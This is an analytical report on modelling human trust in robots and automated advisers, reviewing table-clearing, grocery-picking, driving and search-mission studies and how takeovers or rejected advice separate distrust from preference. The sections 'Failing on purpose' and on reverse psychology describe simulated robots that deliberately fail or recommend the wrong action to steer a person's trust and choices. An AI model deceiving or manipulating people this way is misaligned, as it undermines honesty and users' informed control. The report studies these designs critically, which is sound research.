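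The trust thresholds resemble the threshold for b in the decision rule. Jeevanandam and Jain argue that personal thresholds make ratings useful even though people use the scale differently. A trust rating of 60 means little on its own, but it suggests that a driver whose threshold is 70 is close to switching the automation on. Comparing ratings with thresholds works for prediction but does not reveal the driver's values, because a threshold of 70 could belong to someone who needs a b of 0.7 or to someone who needs only 0.5 and rates everything 20 points too high.

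The experiment also has no condition that changes b alone. In construction zones, trust tended to fall while perceived risk and workload rose. Driving by hand is probably harder there, and an accident involving workers would be worse, so r_T and r_F may have changed along with b. The automation never made an error, so no takeover was needed to correct one, but the drivers did not know this and could still have sincerely doubted the car.

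### Timing, and what people mean by trust

An honest and accurate rating may still describe the wrong moment. Suppose operator A feels calm between attempts and rates the arm 80, but b drops to 0.5 as the arm reaches for the glass. An analyst who used the rating would mistake A for operator B. Drivers who rate their trust at a red light could mislead an analyst in the same way if their doubts arise in the construction zone and pass before the next stop.

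Ratings given after a choice have a different problem, which is that the choice itself may affect them. In the penguin game, trust ratings were about 29 points higher after rounds in which participants had used the assistant, controlling for collisions, time and self-confidence. Trust may have made participants more likely to use the assistant, but using it may also have raised their trust, or they may have rated it highly to be consistent with their choice. The same doubt applies to the trust ratings in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing study.

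Ratings of trust and self-confidence also rose together, with about 3 more points of trust for every extra 10 points of self-confidence. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that each affects the other, but some people may give high marks to everything. Subtracting one rating from the other, as Lee and Moray did, would cancel the effect of that habit if it raised both ratings equally, but it would not correct for people who are generous only when rating machines.

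A deeper problem is that researchers disagree about what "trust" in the question means. In their review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See found that it had been defined as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable and a kind of behaviour. They define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when time and effort allow.

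If Lee and See are right, a trust rating should not be used as b. An arm that skilfully removes a glass its owner wanted to keep does not serve the owner's goals. Operator B could therefore rate trust at 20 while being 80% sure that the arm will succeed. Participants in the penguin game read another definition of trust, as "assured reliance" on the character, ability, strength or truth of someone or something. A low rating could mean that the assistant seemed incompetent or that the participant did not want to rely on it.

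There is evidence that trust ratings track something like b in some settings. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that operators in a simulated process control task based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. When the task sets the goal, as in a plant that should produce as much juice as possible, operators may have little to dislike except the loss of manual control.

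People have more to disagree with when a car drives them. In a simulator study with 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, trust fell when drivers thought the car was going faster, or braking harder or more gently, than they expected. Defensive drivers also found these manoeuvres less appropriate when the car drove aggressively than when it drove defensively. Some of them may have feared a crash, but others may have been sure of arriving safely and still disliked the ride. Reported trust can also fall when a robot and a person value outcomes differently, as in a search mission described later.

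A narrower question would avoid some of this confusion. Jeevanandam and Jain's question about the current risk of an accident is closer to b than their question about trust, although it does not specify who would be driving. A researcher could ask the operator how likely the table-clearing arm is to move the glass without breaking it. The answer would still depend on the operator's honesty and skill with probabilities, and it would not show whether the operator wanted the glass moved.

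## A table-clearing robot and objects of different value

An experimenter can also learn about b by varying the stakes, since the same doubt should matter more when a failure would be more serious. Chen and colleagues did this in their table-clearing study, where a robot arm cleared three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, one at a time. Whenever the arm started towards an object, the participant could let it continue or take over and put the object on the tray themselves.

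Chen and colleagues told participants beforehand what each outcome was worth. The table's last column adds the threshold from the decision rule, (r_T − r_F)/(r_S − r_F).

| Object | Arm succeeds (r_S) | Arm fails (r_F) | Takeover (r_T) | b below which a takeover pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

For the can, letting the arm continue is worth 2b − 4(1−b), or 6b − 4, which is negative if b is below about 0.67. For the glass, it is worth 12b − 9, which is negative if b is below 0.75. An operator whose b is 0.7 for both objects should therefore let the arm clear the can but take over for the glass.

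Letting the arm continue with the bottle is worth b, which cannot be less than 0, the value of taking over. Even an operator who was certain the arm would drop the bottle would lose nothing by letting it try, because they could pick the bottle up again. Distrust therefore cannot justify taking over at the bottle. An operator who does so either puts some value on moving the bottle themselves or is choosing noisily.

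This conclusion holds only if the participant's own values match the announced ones. Someone who hates picking things up off the floor might value a dropped bottle at −1, which would raise their threshold to 0.5. They could then take over out of distrust.

### From trust to belief to takeover

Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got usable data from 222. Participants watched a video of the robot arm reaching for an object, chose whether to take over, and watched the result. The arm always succeeded in one session and often failed in another.

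They rated their trust before the first object and again after each one. The questionnaire, which Muir had developed for plant operators, asked how far they could predict the robot's behaviour, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The average of the four answers, from 1 to 7, is the trust rating θ. Because this rating is not b, the model derives b from it:

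b_j = S(γ_j·θ + η_j)

P(takeover at object j) = 1 − S(b_j·r_S,j + (1−b_j)·r_F,j)

S is the logistic function, and j is the bottle, can or glass. η_j sets the general level of belief about the object, and γ_j sets how strongly that belief rises with the trust rating. The second equation is the choice model used throughout this report, with r_T = 0 and k = 1.

Suppose γ is 0.6 and η is −1.8 for every object (these numbers are invented). If a participant's trust rating rises from 3 to 6, b rises from 0.5 to 0.86. The probability of a takeover at the glass then falls from 95% to 21%, but at the bottle it falls only from 38% to 30%.

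A third equation predicts the next rating from the current one and what just happened. Ratings tended to rise after the arm succeeded and fall after it failed. They stayed about the same or fell slightly after a takeover.

These equations form the trust-POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the person's trust is the hidden state. Unlike the model of the penguin game, it has a reward function. The robot assigns a probability to each level of trust, updates these probabilities after each choice the person makes, and picks the order of objects that should earn the most reward over the whole task.

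With the invented numbers above, suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to ratings of 3 and 6. A takeover at the glass would raise the probability of the lower rating to 82%, while a takeover at the bottle would raise it only to 56%. But the robot would make the same inference about someone who trusts it completely and just wants to carry the glass themselves.

### What varying the stakes can separate

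To see what the three objects could reveal, let m be the value an operator puts on acting for its own sake, so that r_T = m. The advantage of taking over is then

- m − b for the bottle
- m + 4 − 6b for the can
- m + 9 − 12b for the glass

If b falls by 0.1, this advantage rises by 0.1 for the bottle, 0.6 for the can and 1.2 for the glass. If m rises by 0.1, the advantage rises by 0.1 for all three. Growing distrust should therefore mainly increase takeovers at the glass. But an operator's preference for doing the task themselves should be easiest to notice at the bottle, where little else is at stake.

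If b, m and k are the same for every object, the three takeover rates are enough to determine them. The log-odds for the can minus those for the bottle equal k·(4 − 5b), and the log-odds for the glass minus those for the can equal k·(5 − 6b). The ratio of these two differences depends only on b. An operator who takes over more often at the can than at the bottle must have a b below 0.8, whatever their m and k.

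In practice the estimate would be fragile. The two invented operators below differ in how much they trust the robot and in how much they like acting themselves, yet they take over at almost the same rates.

| b | m | k | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 45% | 57% | 75% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.33 | 45% | 57% | 72% |

Distinguishing these two rates reliably would take more than a thousand decisions about the glass, even if the other rates were known exactly, and each participant in the study made only one such decision. Pooling participants would provide more decisions but would mix people with different values of b and m.

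Chen and colleagues did not try to estimate m or k, and they let b differ between objects. Letting b differ is reasonable, since a wine glass may be harder to grip than a bottle, but it means a separate belief can explain each of the three takeover rates.

Fixing k at 1 also limits the takeover rates that the model can predict for the bottle to between 27%, when the participant is certain that the arm will succeed, and 50%. The minimum is 12% for the can and 5% for the glass. The model therefore could not fit the behaviour of fully trusting participants who almost never touched the bottle, or who took over for most of the bottles because they enjoyed it.

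### Announced rewards and real values

Everyone in the online study received $1 regardless of how well the team did, so participants could ignore the reward table without losing money. Some may have wanted to finish quickly, found taking over more interesting than watching, or imagined their own glassware on the table.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot share a measure of success, and that a success by the robot is always better than a takeover because it saves the person effort. In the notation used here, r_S is above r_T for every object, so their analysis rules out dislike by assumption.

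To show how much depends on these assumptions, the table below uses invented takeover rates of 30% for bottles, 40% for cans and 60% for glasses. The third column gives the b that fits each rate under the announced rewards. The last column instead gives the r_S that fits if participants were certain the arm would succeed with every object. Both columns use r_T = 0 and k = 1.

| Object | Takeover rate | b, if rewards are as announced | r_S, if b = 1 |
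|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 30% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Can | 40% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Glass | 60% | 0.72 | −0.41 |

Both explanations fit the rates perfectly, as we would expect from the earlier general proof. The first is that participants took over at the glass because their b was just below 0.75. The second is that they had no doubts about the arm but preferred to handle the glass themselves.

The trust ratings do not separate trust from preference, since people who like having the robot do things may also rate it higher. The model with trust would then represent their liking as belief.

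### How much the trust ratings improve the fit

Chen and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one in which b is constant for each object, regardless of trust. They measured fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices people made. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. The log-likelihood was −153.37 for the model with trust and −156.40 for the model without it.

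The difference of 3.03 means that the observed choices are about 21 times as probable under the model with trust. But that model has seven parameters, a γ and an η for each of the three kinds of object and one for the noise in the questionnaire. The simpler model has three, one b for each kind of object.

The Akaike information criterion, a common way to compare models of different sizes, subtracts one from the log-likelihood for every parameter. The simpler model scores −159.40. The model with trust scores −159.37 if it has six parameters, which is practically a tie, and −160.37 if it has seven, which puts the simpler model slightly ahead. A standard significance test gives a similar result. If trust made no difference to the choices, three extra parameters would still produce an improvement in fit at least this large about 11% of the time, and four would about 19% of the time.

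These calculations are rough because they assume that the reported figures are the best each model can achieve and that every choice is independent. Five choices by the same person are probably not independent, which would make the evidence even weaker.

The comparison also seems to cover fewer people than the 222. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper, reports the same two log-likelihoods for the first session, which had 76 usable participants. The larger sample could not have produced these figures under the equations above. The model never gives any choice about a bottle a probability above 73%, so 222 people with three bottles each would bring the log-likelihood below −208 even without counting the choices about the can.

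The 76 participants made 380 choices. The typical probability assigned to a participant's actual choice was 66.3% for the model without trust and 66.8% for the model with it. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest fit of both models to large differences between people, and list the use of a single behavioural model for everyone as a limitation.

So the gain in fit only weakly supports the idea that trust affects takeovers. It also provides no evidence on whether dislike played a part, because both models use the announced rewards and neither allows for dislike.

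### Changing the order of the objects

The follow-up experiments provide better evidence. In one condition the robot followed the trust-POMDP, moving the three bottles first, then the can, then the glass. In the other it followed a "myopic" strategy that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, moving the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The arm always succeeded, but participants did not know that it would. The robot estimated trust from its model, without access to the questionnaire answers.

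Of the 201 people in the online experiment, 101 saw the trust-POMDP order and 100 saw the myopic one. Another 20 people worked with a real robot, 10 in each condition. The table shows how much lower the takeover rate was with the trust-POMDP order.

| Experiment | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online (201 people) | 54% lower | 31% lower |
| In person (20 people) | 100% lower | 71% lower |

Teams also earned significantly more reward with the trust-POMDP order in both experiments, by 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in person. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller online because participants were watching videos and some did not pay full attention. But the in-person percentages come from very few choices. With ten people in each condition and one glass per person, a 71% reduction corresponds to a fall from seven takeovers to two.

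In-person participants took over by pressing a button to stop the arm and then removing the object by hand. Online participants just chose to take over and watched a video. The announced value of a takeover was 0 in both cases, although it clearly took more effort in person.

The fall in takeovers is evidence that at least some takeovers in the myopic condition came from distrust. Watching the arm handle four other objects gives people a reason to raise b but no obvious reason to change how much they want the glass cleared. The remaining takeovers could reflect dislike, noise or doubts that four successes had not removed.

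However, the order changed more than b. By the fifth object, participants had got used to letting the arm work and may have been tired of deciding. If taking over had become less appealing for either reason, r_T would have fallen. Comparing the two orders cannot separate a fall in r_T from growing trust. A third group that waited through four rounds without seeing the robot act would have shown how much the delay alone mattered.

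Average reported trust followed a similar course in the two conditions, with no significant difference. This is surprising if the trust-POMDP order worked by building trust. Chen and colleagues attribute it to early successes raising trust more than later ones. In the myopic condition, more people took over at the start, but those who let the arm move the glass or the can saw it succeed at something risky straight away, and their trust rose enough to make up for those who took over when averaged together.

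Trust could still have caused the difference in takeovers. The relevant measure for the glass is the participant's trust when the arm reaches for it, and the arm did so at the first step in one condition and at the fifth in the other. Even if trust rises at the same pace in both groups, it will be higher at the fifth step than at the first. The comparison of averages also had little statistical power in the in-person experiment, where each group had only ten people.

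### Failing on purpose

Misreading a takeover can matter more when the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues simulated an arm that had a 90% chance of breaking the glass, so it was better for the person to take over when the arm reached for it. The robot could also fail on purpose. Under the best policy, it started with the can, partly to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately dropped bottles to lower that trust, so that the person would take over at the glass. If the person took over at the can, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went for the glass without trying to lower trust further.

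Suppose someone took over at the can because they wanted to move it themselves. Their b for the glass might be 0.95, so that letting the arm continue would seem worth 2.4 to them. The robot would wrongly expect them to step in, and would probably break the glass. The simulations could not reveal this error, because the simulated people followed the same model that the robot used to interpret them.

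Even without such errors, the benefit was small. The policy earned −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for a policy that simply maximised trust, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

### Fixed payoffs and varying difficulty

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) kept the rewards fixed and varied the task's difficulty instead. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. A success was worth 3, a failure −4 and a takeover 0, so taking over had the higher expected score only if b was below 4/7, or about 0.57. The robot succeeded on 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles blocked the arm's direct path.

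The 33 usable participants took over on 0.6% of the easy trials and 18.5% of the hard ones. The payoffs were the same, so the natural explanation is a lower b on the hard trials. If participants knew the true success rate on easy trials and cared only about the payoffs, their takeover rate on those trials implies a k of about 1.8. With that k, the rate on hard trials implies a b of about 0.69, slightly below the true 0.75.

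But this estimate depends on the assumed value of a takeover, as in the table-clearing study. Participants took over by steering the arm with a joystick. If they disliked this enough to value it at −1 on every trial, b on the hard trials would be 0.59. The obstacles may also have made steering harder, so r_T may have changed along with b.

Mangalindan and colleagues used participants' choices to estimate a hidden state, which they called trust, that could be high or low. They counted every takeover as a bad experience with the robot, reasoning that the person must have expected it to fail. The estimated probability of high trust rose with participants' own trust ratings. But a participant who took over just to use the joystick would still have counted as someone who expected a failure.

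Both studies supply the person's values instead of estimating them. Chen and colleagues specified the reward function by hand, and they acknowledge that this may be difficult in practice and that a robot might instead learn it from human demonstrations. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), the robot is uncertain about what its partner wants and can do, and it also models the partner's beliefs about what the robot can do.

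## A search mission in which trust and values are estimated together

The table-clearing and grocery studies took people's values as given. But in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) let people decide how much each outcome mattered and built a system that estimates both their values and their trust.

Participants play a soldier who searches 40 buildings for gunmen. Before each building, a drone reports the probability of a threat inside. A software adviser then recommends either using an armoured robot for protection or going in without it. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds. Going in without it is quicker, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if there is a gunman. The participant accepts or rejects the advice, finds out what was in the building, and rates their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100.

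Participants who reject this advice override a recommendation rather than take over a moving machine. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, make a similar distinction between supervising a robot that does the work and receiving recommendations from one. Participants choose either option by pressing a key, so overriding the adviser takes no more effort than agreeing with it. They also learn whether there was a gunman whichever option they choose, while operators rarely get such feedback after a takeover.

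### The joint model

The adviser represents each participant's values by a single number, w, which is the weight they put on health. The weight on time is 1 − w. In the simulations that Bhat and colleagues ran before the experiment, meeting a gunman without protection costs 10 units of health and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If the probability of a threat is d, the advantage of using the armoured robot is therefore

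10·[w·d − (1−w)]

The logistic function turns this advantage into the probability that a participant who is deciding alone would use the armoured robot, with choice noise k as before. Let q be the probability that the participant would choose the recommended action unaided. The model then says that

P(rejection) = (1−t)·(1−q)

where t is trust. With probability t, the participant simply follows the advice. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and they may still end up doing what the adviser recommended.

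This t differs from b. The closest counterpart of b would be the participant's probability that the advice is right, which they would weigh against the stakes. The model doesn't include this weighing, so a participant with a t of 0.6 would follow advice to go in unprotected at least 60% of the time, even if the drone reported a 99% chance of a gunman.

The model uses a Beta distribution to describe how trust changes. This is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β, and whose average is α/(α+β). Good advice increases α and bad advice increases β. If α is 6 and β is 4, average trust is 0.6. Good advice that adds 1 to α would raise it to 0.64, and bad advice that adds 1 to β would lower it to 0.55. Each participant has their own starting values and reactions to good and bad advice.

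*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of trust model with a simpler rule for rejections. In that study, 45 people each searched 100 buildings, and the model assumed that they rejected advice with probability 1 − t. The rule leaves out personal values, so the model treats a participant who rejects advice because they are in a hurry the same way as one who rejects it because they doubt it.

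Bhat and colleagues called one group in that study "disbelievers" because their trust ratings stayed low. They had lower expectations of automation than the other participants, which suggests they doubted the adviser from the start. But the adviser used the same weights for everyone, so some disbelievers may have disagreed with its priorities.

An adviser that mistakes disagreement for distrust can also give worse advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated an adviser that assumes distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends. When trust was low, it deliberately recommended the wrong action so that the person would choose the right one. Someone who had rejected earlier advice only because they cared more about time might follow this wrong advice. Guo and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the adviser an extra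 reward for gaining trust. The joint model instead assumes that people who ignore the advice make up their own minds, which removes the incentive to recommend the wrong action. Bhat and colleagues found that this model needed no extra reward as long as the adviser and the person had the same values.

### Opposite recommendations

A single rejection rate does not determine both t and q. Suppose a participant rejects 10% of recommendations to use the armoured robot at buildings with a 70% chance of a threat. This rate fits both a t of 0.6 with a q of 0.75 (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1) and a t of 0.8 with a q of 0.5 (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

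Giving the opposite recommendation at the same threat level removes the ambiguity. If the participant would use the armoured robot 75% of the time when deciding alone, they would go in without it 25% of the time. When the adviser recommends going in without it, they therefore reject the advice with probability (1−t) × 0.75. In general, the two rejection rates are

- (1−t)·(1−q) when the adviser recommends the armoured robot
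- (1−t)·q when the adviser recommends going in without it

where q now stands for the chance of using the armoured robot unaided. The two rates add up to 1 − t, and dividing the second by the sum gives q. Rates of 10% and 30% add up to 40%, so t is 0.6, and q is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The table shows how the second recommendation separates three participants who look identical under the first.

| t | Chance of using the armoured robot unaided | Rejects "use it" | Rejects "do not use it" |
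|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

t also measures how much the advice changes what the participant does. The participant in the middle row uses the armoured robot 90% of the time when the adviser recommends it and 30% when the adviser recommends against it, so t is the difference, 60 percentage points. The participant in the top row does the same thing whatever the adviser recommends.

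The test assumes that t is the same for both recommendations. But someone might readily accept advice to be careful and hesitate over advice to take a risk. Rates of 10% and 30% would also fit a participant who has no leaning either way (q = 0.5), follows 80% of recommendations to use the armoured robot and follows 40% of recommendations to go in without it. With two values of t, we have three unknowns and only two rates from which to estimate them.

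It also assumes that the advice does not change the participant's estimate of the danger. In this mission it reasonably could, because the adviser has prior information about each building that the participant lacks. A participant who never follows advice blindly might still take a recommendation to use the armoured robot as a sign of danger. If they use that robot 90% of the time after that recommendation and 70% after the opposite one, the test gives a t of 0.2. This number measures the influence of the advice, even though the participant has thought about every decision.

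Guo and colleagues' reverse-psychology model is harder to detect when trust is high. Under that model, a participant with t = 0.9 would reject each recommendation 10% of the time, like the participant in the bottom row of the table. A participant with t = 0.3 would reject each one 70% of the time. These rates add up to 140%, and the joint model cannot produce a sum above 100%.

### Separating the weight from choice noise

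Even if we know q, we don't know w. Suppose a participant, deciding alone, uses the armoured robot 75% of the time when the threat level is 70%. They might care moderately about health and choose fairly consistently, or care a great deal about health and choose more erratically. We can distinguish these possibilities by also observing their choices at a second threat level.

| w | k | Threat level at which both options are equally good | Uses it at 70% threat | Uses it at 30% threat |
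|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 43% | 75% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 11% | 75% | 59% |

The log-odds of using the armoured robot rise linearly with d. The line crosses zero at d = (1−w)/w, where both options are equally good, so the crossing point gives w. The slope then gives k. Two threat levels are enough to draw the line in theory, but a third would show whether it is straight.

This method relies on the participant accepting the drone's report. Suppose someone with a w of 0.7 thinks the drone exaggerates and mentally halves every threat level it reports. They would switch to the armoured robot at a reported threat of 86% instead of 43%, and the model would give them a w of 0.54, so their distrust of the drone would look like impatience. The trust ratings would not reveal the error, because Bhat and colleagues told participants that the drone and the adviser were separate and asked them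 to rate only the adviser.

The value of w also depends on the costs in the model. Guo and colleagues point out that changing the units of health and time has the same effect as changing the weights. In the experiment, a gunman takes 5 points of health from the soldier, and using the armoured robot takes about 1% of the 25 minutes available. If the soldier starts with 100 points, someone who values 1% of health and 1% of time equally should use the robot whenever the threat is above 20%. In the simulation, where the two costs are equal, someone with a w of 0.5 would have no reason to use it unless a threat was certain. A participant who sets a slider halfway between health and time may therefore be far more cautious than a model with a w of 0.5.

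### How the adviser estimates both

The adviser in the experiments estimated each participant's trust parameters from their ratings, rather than using opposite recommendations to find t. It then learned w from their choices by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a probability for every possible weight and, after each choice, raises the probability of the weights that made that choice likely.

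Trust affects what the adviser learns when the participant accepts advice, but not when they reject it. Consider two possible weights, one that gives the participant a 90% chance of choosing the recommended action unaided and another that gives them a 10% chance. A rejection multiplies the odds of the second weight over the first by nine, whatever t is, because the factor 1 − t cancels. An acceptance multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 3.3 when t is 0.2 but by only 1.2 when t is 0.8, because someone who nearly always follows advice reveals little about what they want by following it.

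An inaccurate trust rating can therefore distort the estimate of values. Suppose a participant always decides for themselves and uses the armoured robot 75% of the time at some threat level, so they reject 25% of recommendations to use it. If they politely rate their trust at about 60, the adviser sets t to 0.6 and counts many of their agreements as trust. The 25% rejection rate then gives a q of only 0.375. The adviser would estimate that this participant usually prefers to go in unprotected, although they prefer the armoured robot three times out of four.

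The model thus relies heavily on the ratings to separate trust from values, and they have the same weaknesses as the ratings that plant operators and drivers gave. The model also uses one number for both the trust that participants report on the slider and t in the rejection formula, which is how often they simply follow advice. A participant could think highly of an adviser and still make every decision alone, especially when the screen shows the threat level and the time each option would take.

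### Three advisers and two starting points

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the adviser. The "non-learner" kept a fixed weight and assumed the participant shared it. The "non-adaptive learner" learned the participant's weight and used it to predict their trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own fixed weight. The "adaptive learner" adopted the weight it learned. Every participant completed one 40-building mission with each version, in varying order. Participants knew they should protect the soldier and finish quickly, but nobody told them how to balance the two.

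The first experiment had 30 participants. Its adviser started from an informed prior, an initial estimate of people's weights based on data from earlier participants at the same university. On average, those earlier participants cared more about health than time. The second experiment had 24 new participants, and its adviser started from a uniform prior, under which every weight is equally likely.

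| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, informed prior | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Agreements out of 40, informed prior | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Average trust, uniform prior | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Agreements out of 40, uniform prior | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

With the uniform prior, participants trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either of the others and agreed with it about seven more times per mission. They also reported less frustration and thought they had performed better. In the earlier study by Bhat and colleagues, 12 engineering students also trusted the adaptive version most and agreed with it most often.

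With the informed prior, adapting brought no clear benefit. Trust, agreement, workload and performance did not differ significantly. The one significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable.

Shared values may still have mattered in the first experiment, where the informed prior had already given all three advisers roughly the right weight and left little to learn. The non-learner, which never adapts, received an average trust of 0.73 with the informed prior and 0.42 with the uniform one. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the ratings come from different groups of people. Still, the participants in both experiments were students at the same university, and the gap is larger than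 any between the advisers in the second experiment. It suggests that trust depends on whether the adviser's weight fits the person, however the adviser got that weight.

Performance did not differ significantly in the second experiment either. Bhat and colleagues attribute this to the screen usually giving participants enough information to decide without the adviser, which led them to make similar choices in all three missions. The adaptive learner's recommendations matched participants' choices more often because it had learned to predict those choices.

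If that is right, the advice hardly changed anyone's choices, so t, as the model defines it, was close to zero with all three advisers. The rise in agreement would then reflect a higher q. Average reported trust still ranged from 0.42 to 0.65, so the slider would be measuring something other than a tendency to follow advice. Comparing how often the same participant used the armoured robot with each adviser, at similar threat levels, would help test this explanation.

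### Whether the advice varied enough

The test by opposite recommendations needs the adviser to recommend both options at the same threat level. The fixed-weight advisers in the second experiment probably did this rarely, if at all. In the 12-person study, Bhat and colleagues set the non-adaptive advisers' weights from the uniform prior, which has an average of 0.5. At that weight, with the simulation's costs, the expected outcome of going in unprotected is always at least as good as that of using the armoured robot. If the second experiment used the same weight and costs, its fixed-weight advisers would almost never have recommended the armoured robot, except perhaps to maintain trust.

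In that case, the rejections of the non-learner's advice can be explained in very different ways. Participants rejected its advice about 11.8 times per mission, and 23 of the 40 buildings contained gunmen. They may have been cautious and wanted the armoured robot at all 23 of those buildings, but followed the advice about half the time, which gives a t of 0.49. Or they may have been less cautious, wanted the armoured robot at only about 12 buildings, and ignored the advice completely.

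The adaptive learner creates a different problem, because trust becomes harder to check as its estimate of a participant's values improves. Once it has estimated the participant's weight accurately, it recommends the armoured robot at high threat levels and advises against it at low ones, just as the participant would. It is then unlikely to give opposite advice at the same threat level, which leaves fewer opportunities to check how much of the participant's agreement comes from trust.

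Participants probably did receive opposite advice in different missions. At a 90% threat, the non-learner might recommend going in unprotected, while the adaptive learner recommends the armoured robot to the same participant. But we cannot combine these missions as if t were constant, because participants reported very different levels of trust in the two advisers. If each adviser has a separate t, there are again three unknowns and only two rejection rates.

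Threat levels varied more usefully. In the simulation, the drone's reports clustered around 10% for empty buildings and 90% for buildings with a gunman. These two clusters are enough to separate w from k if people choose fairly erratically. But two consistent people with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would both use the armoured robot almost every time at 90% and almost never at 10%. Their choices would differ mainly between 25% and 67%, where the drone gave fewer reports.

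The published results give the total number of agreements for each adviser but do not break them down by recommendation and threat level. The full logs might therefore contain more variation than the averages show, especially early in a mission, when the adaptive learner was still changing its estimate.

A better design would randomize the recommendation at several threat levels. One mission per person would not be enough, because even if all 40 buildings had the same threat level and each recommendation appeared 20 times, rejection rates of 10% and 30% would leave a standard error of about 0.12 on t. Random advice would also often be bad, which would lower the trust the experimenter was trying to measure.

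Values may change during a mission. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) gives the example of a participant who takes more risks because time is running out, and reports that Bhat wants to drop the assumption of fixed preferences. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a later simulation in which the weights depend on the state of the mission. The team deliberately set the risk levels so that the two advisers they compared would behave differently. The adviser that allowed for changing weights achieved better trust and team performance, particularly when the mission passed through more varied states.

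### Preferences inside the trust variable

The joint model has separate variables for trust and values, but the trust variable also depends on the participant's preferences. After each building, the model counts the advice as a success if the recommended action turned out at least as well as the other action would have, according to the participant's own weights.

Suppose the adviser recommends the armoured robot and there is a gunman inside. A participant with a w of 0.7 loses 3 by using the robot and would have lost 7 by going in unprotected, so the model counts the advice as a success and their t rises. For a participant with a w of 0.3, the losses are 7 with the robot and 3 without it. They would rather have taken the injury than lost the time, so the model counts the correct warning as a failure and their t falls. Two people can therefore see the same warnings and the same gunmen and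 end up with different levels of trust only because they want different things.

Guo and colleagues' earlier model scores advice by accuracy instead. Advice to wear protective gear succeeds if there is a threat, and advice not to wear it succeeds if there is none. An adviser that never recommended protection would succeed at the 17 of 40 buildings without a threat, whatever the participant's values. Under the joint model, a participant who puts more weight on health than time would also count 17 successes, but one who puts more weight on time would count all 40.

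The two scores can differ only for people who care more about time, because for everyone else the better action is the one that matches what was in the building. Most participants probably cared more about health, so an accuracy score might have predicted their trust just as well. The figure of 17 out of 40, or 42.5%, is also close to the non-learner's average trust of 0.42 in the second experiment. The match may be a coincidence, since people start with different levels of trust and react differently to good and bad advice.

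This complicates the finding that reported trust depends on shared values. The drone was no less accurate when it worked with the non-learner, and the adaptive version differed by adopting the participant's weight. That is good evidence that matching someone's values can raise the trust they report. But participants could not see the weights. They saw an adviser recommend going in unprotected despite a high threat level, and then they met a gunman. Some may have concluded that the adviser did not care enough about their health, and others that it could not judge danger.

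The advice may also have been bad, not just at odds with participants' preferences. If health and time are measured as percentages, and health is again assumed to start at 100 points, going in unprotected at a 90% threat makes sense only for someone with a w below about 0.18. If the fixed-weight advisers often recommended this, nearly everyone had reason to think them incompetent.

In the model, matching values does not guarantee high trust either. Bhat and colleagues simulated an extremely cautious person with an equally cautious adviser. When threats were uncommon, trust was low even though the two had the same weights. The adviser kept recommending the armoured robot, as the person would have done beforehand, but most buildings turned out to be empty and each unnecessary deployment counted as a failure. The simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, even though the adviser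 had based it on what was likely to happen. Mismatched weights reduced trust only slightly when the threat level was low, but considerably when it was high.

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) supports the link between values and reported trust without using this model. In the study, 89 participants considered advice from five software agents before entering a building to save a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added suggestions that reflected different values, such as following protocol or letting the participant choose the equipment. Participants rated how similar each agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The two ratings correlated at 0.46, and value similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust.

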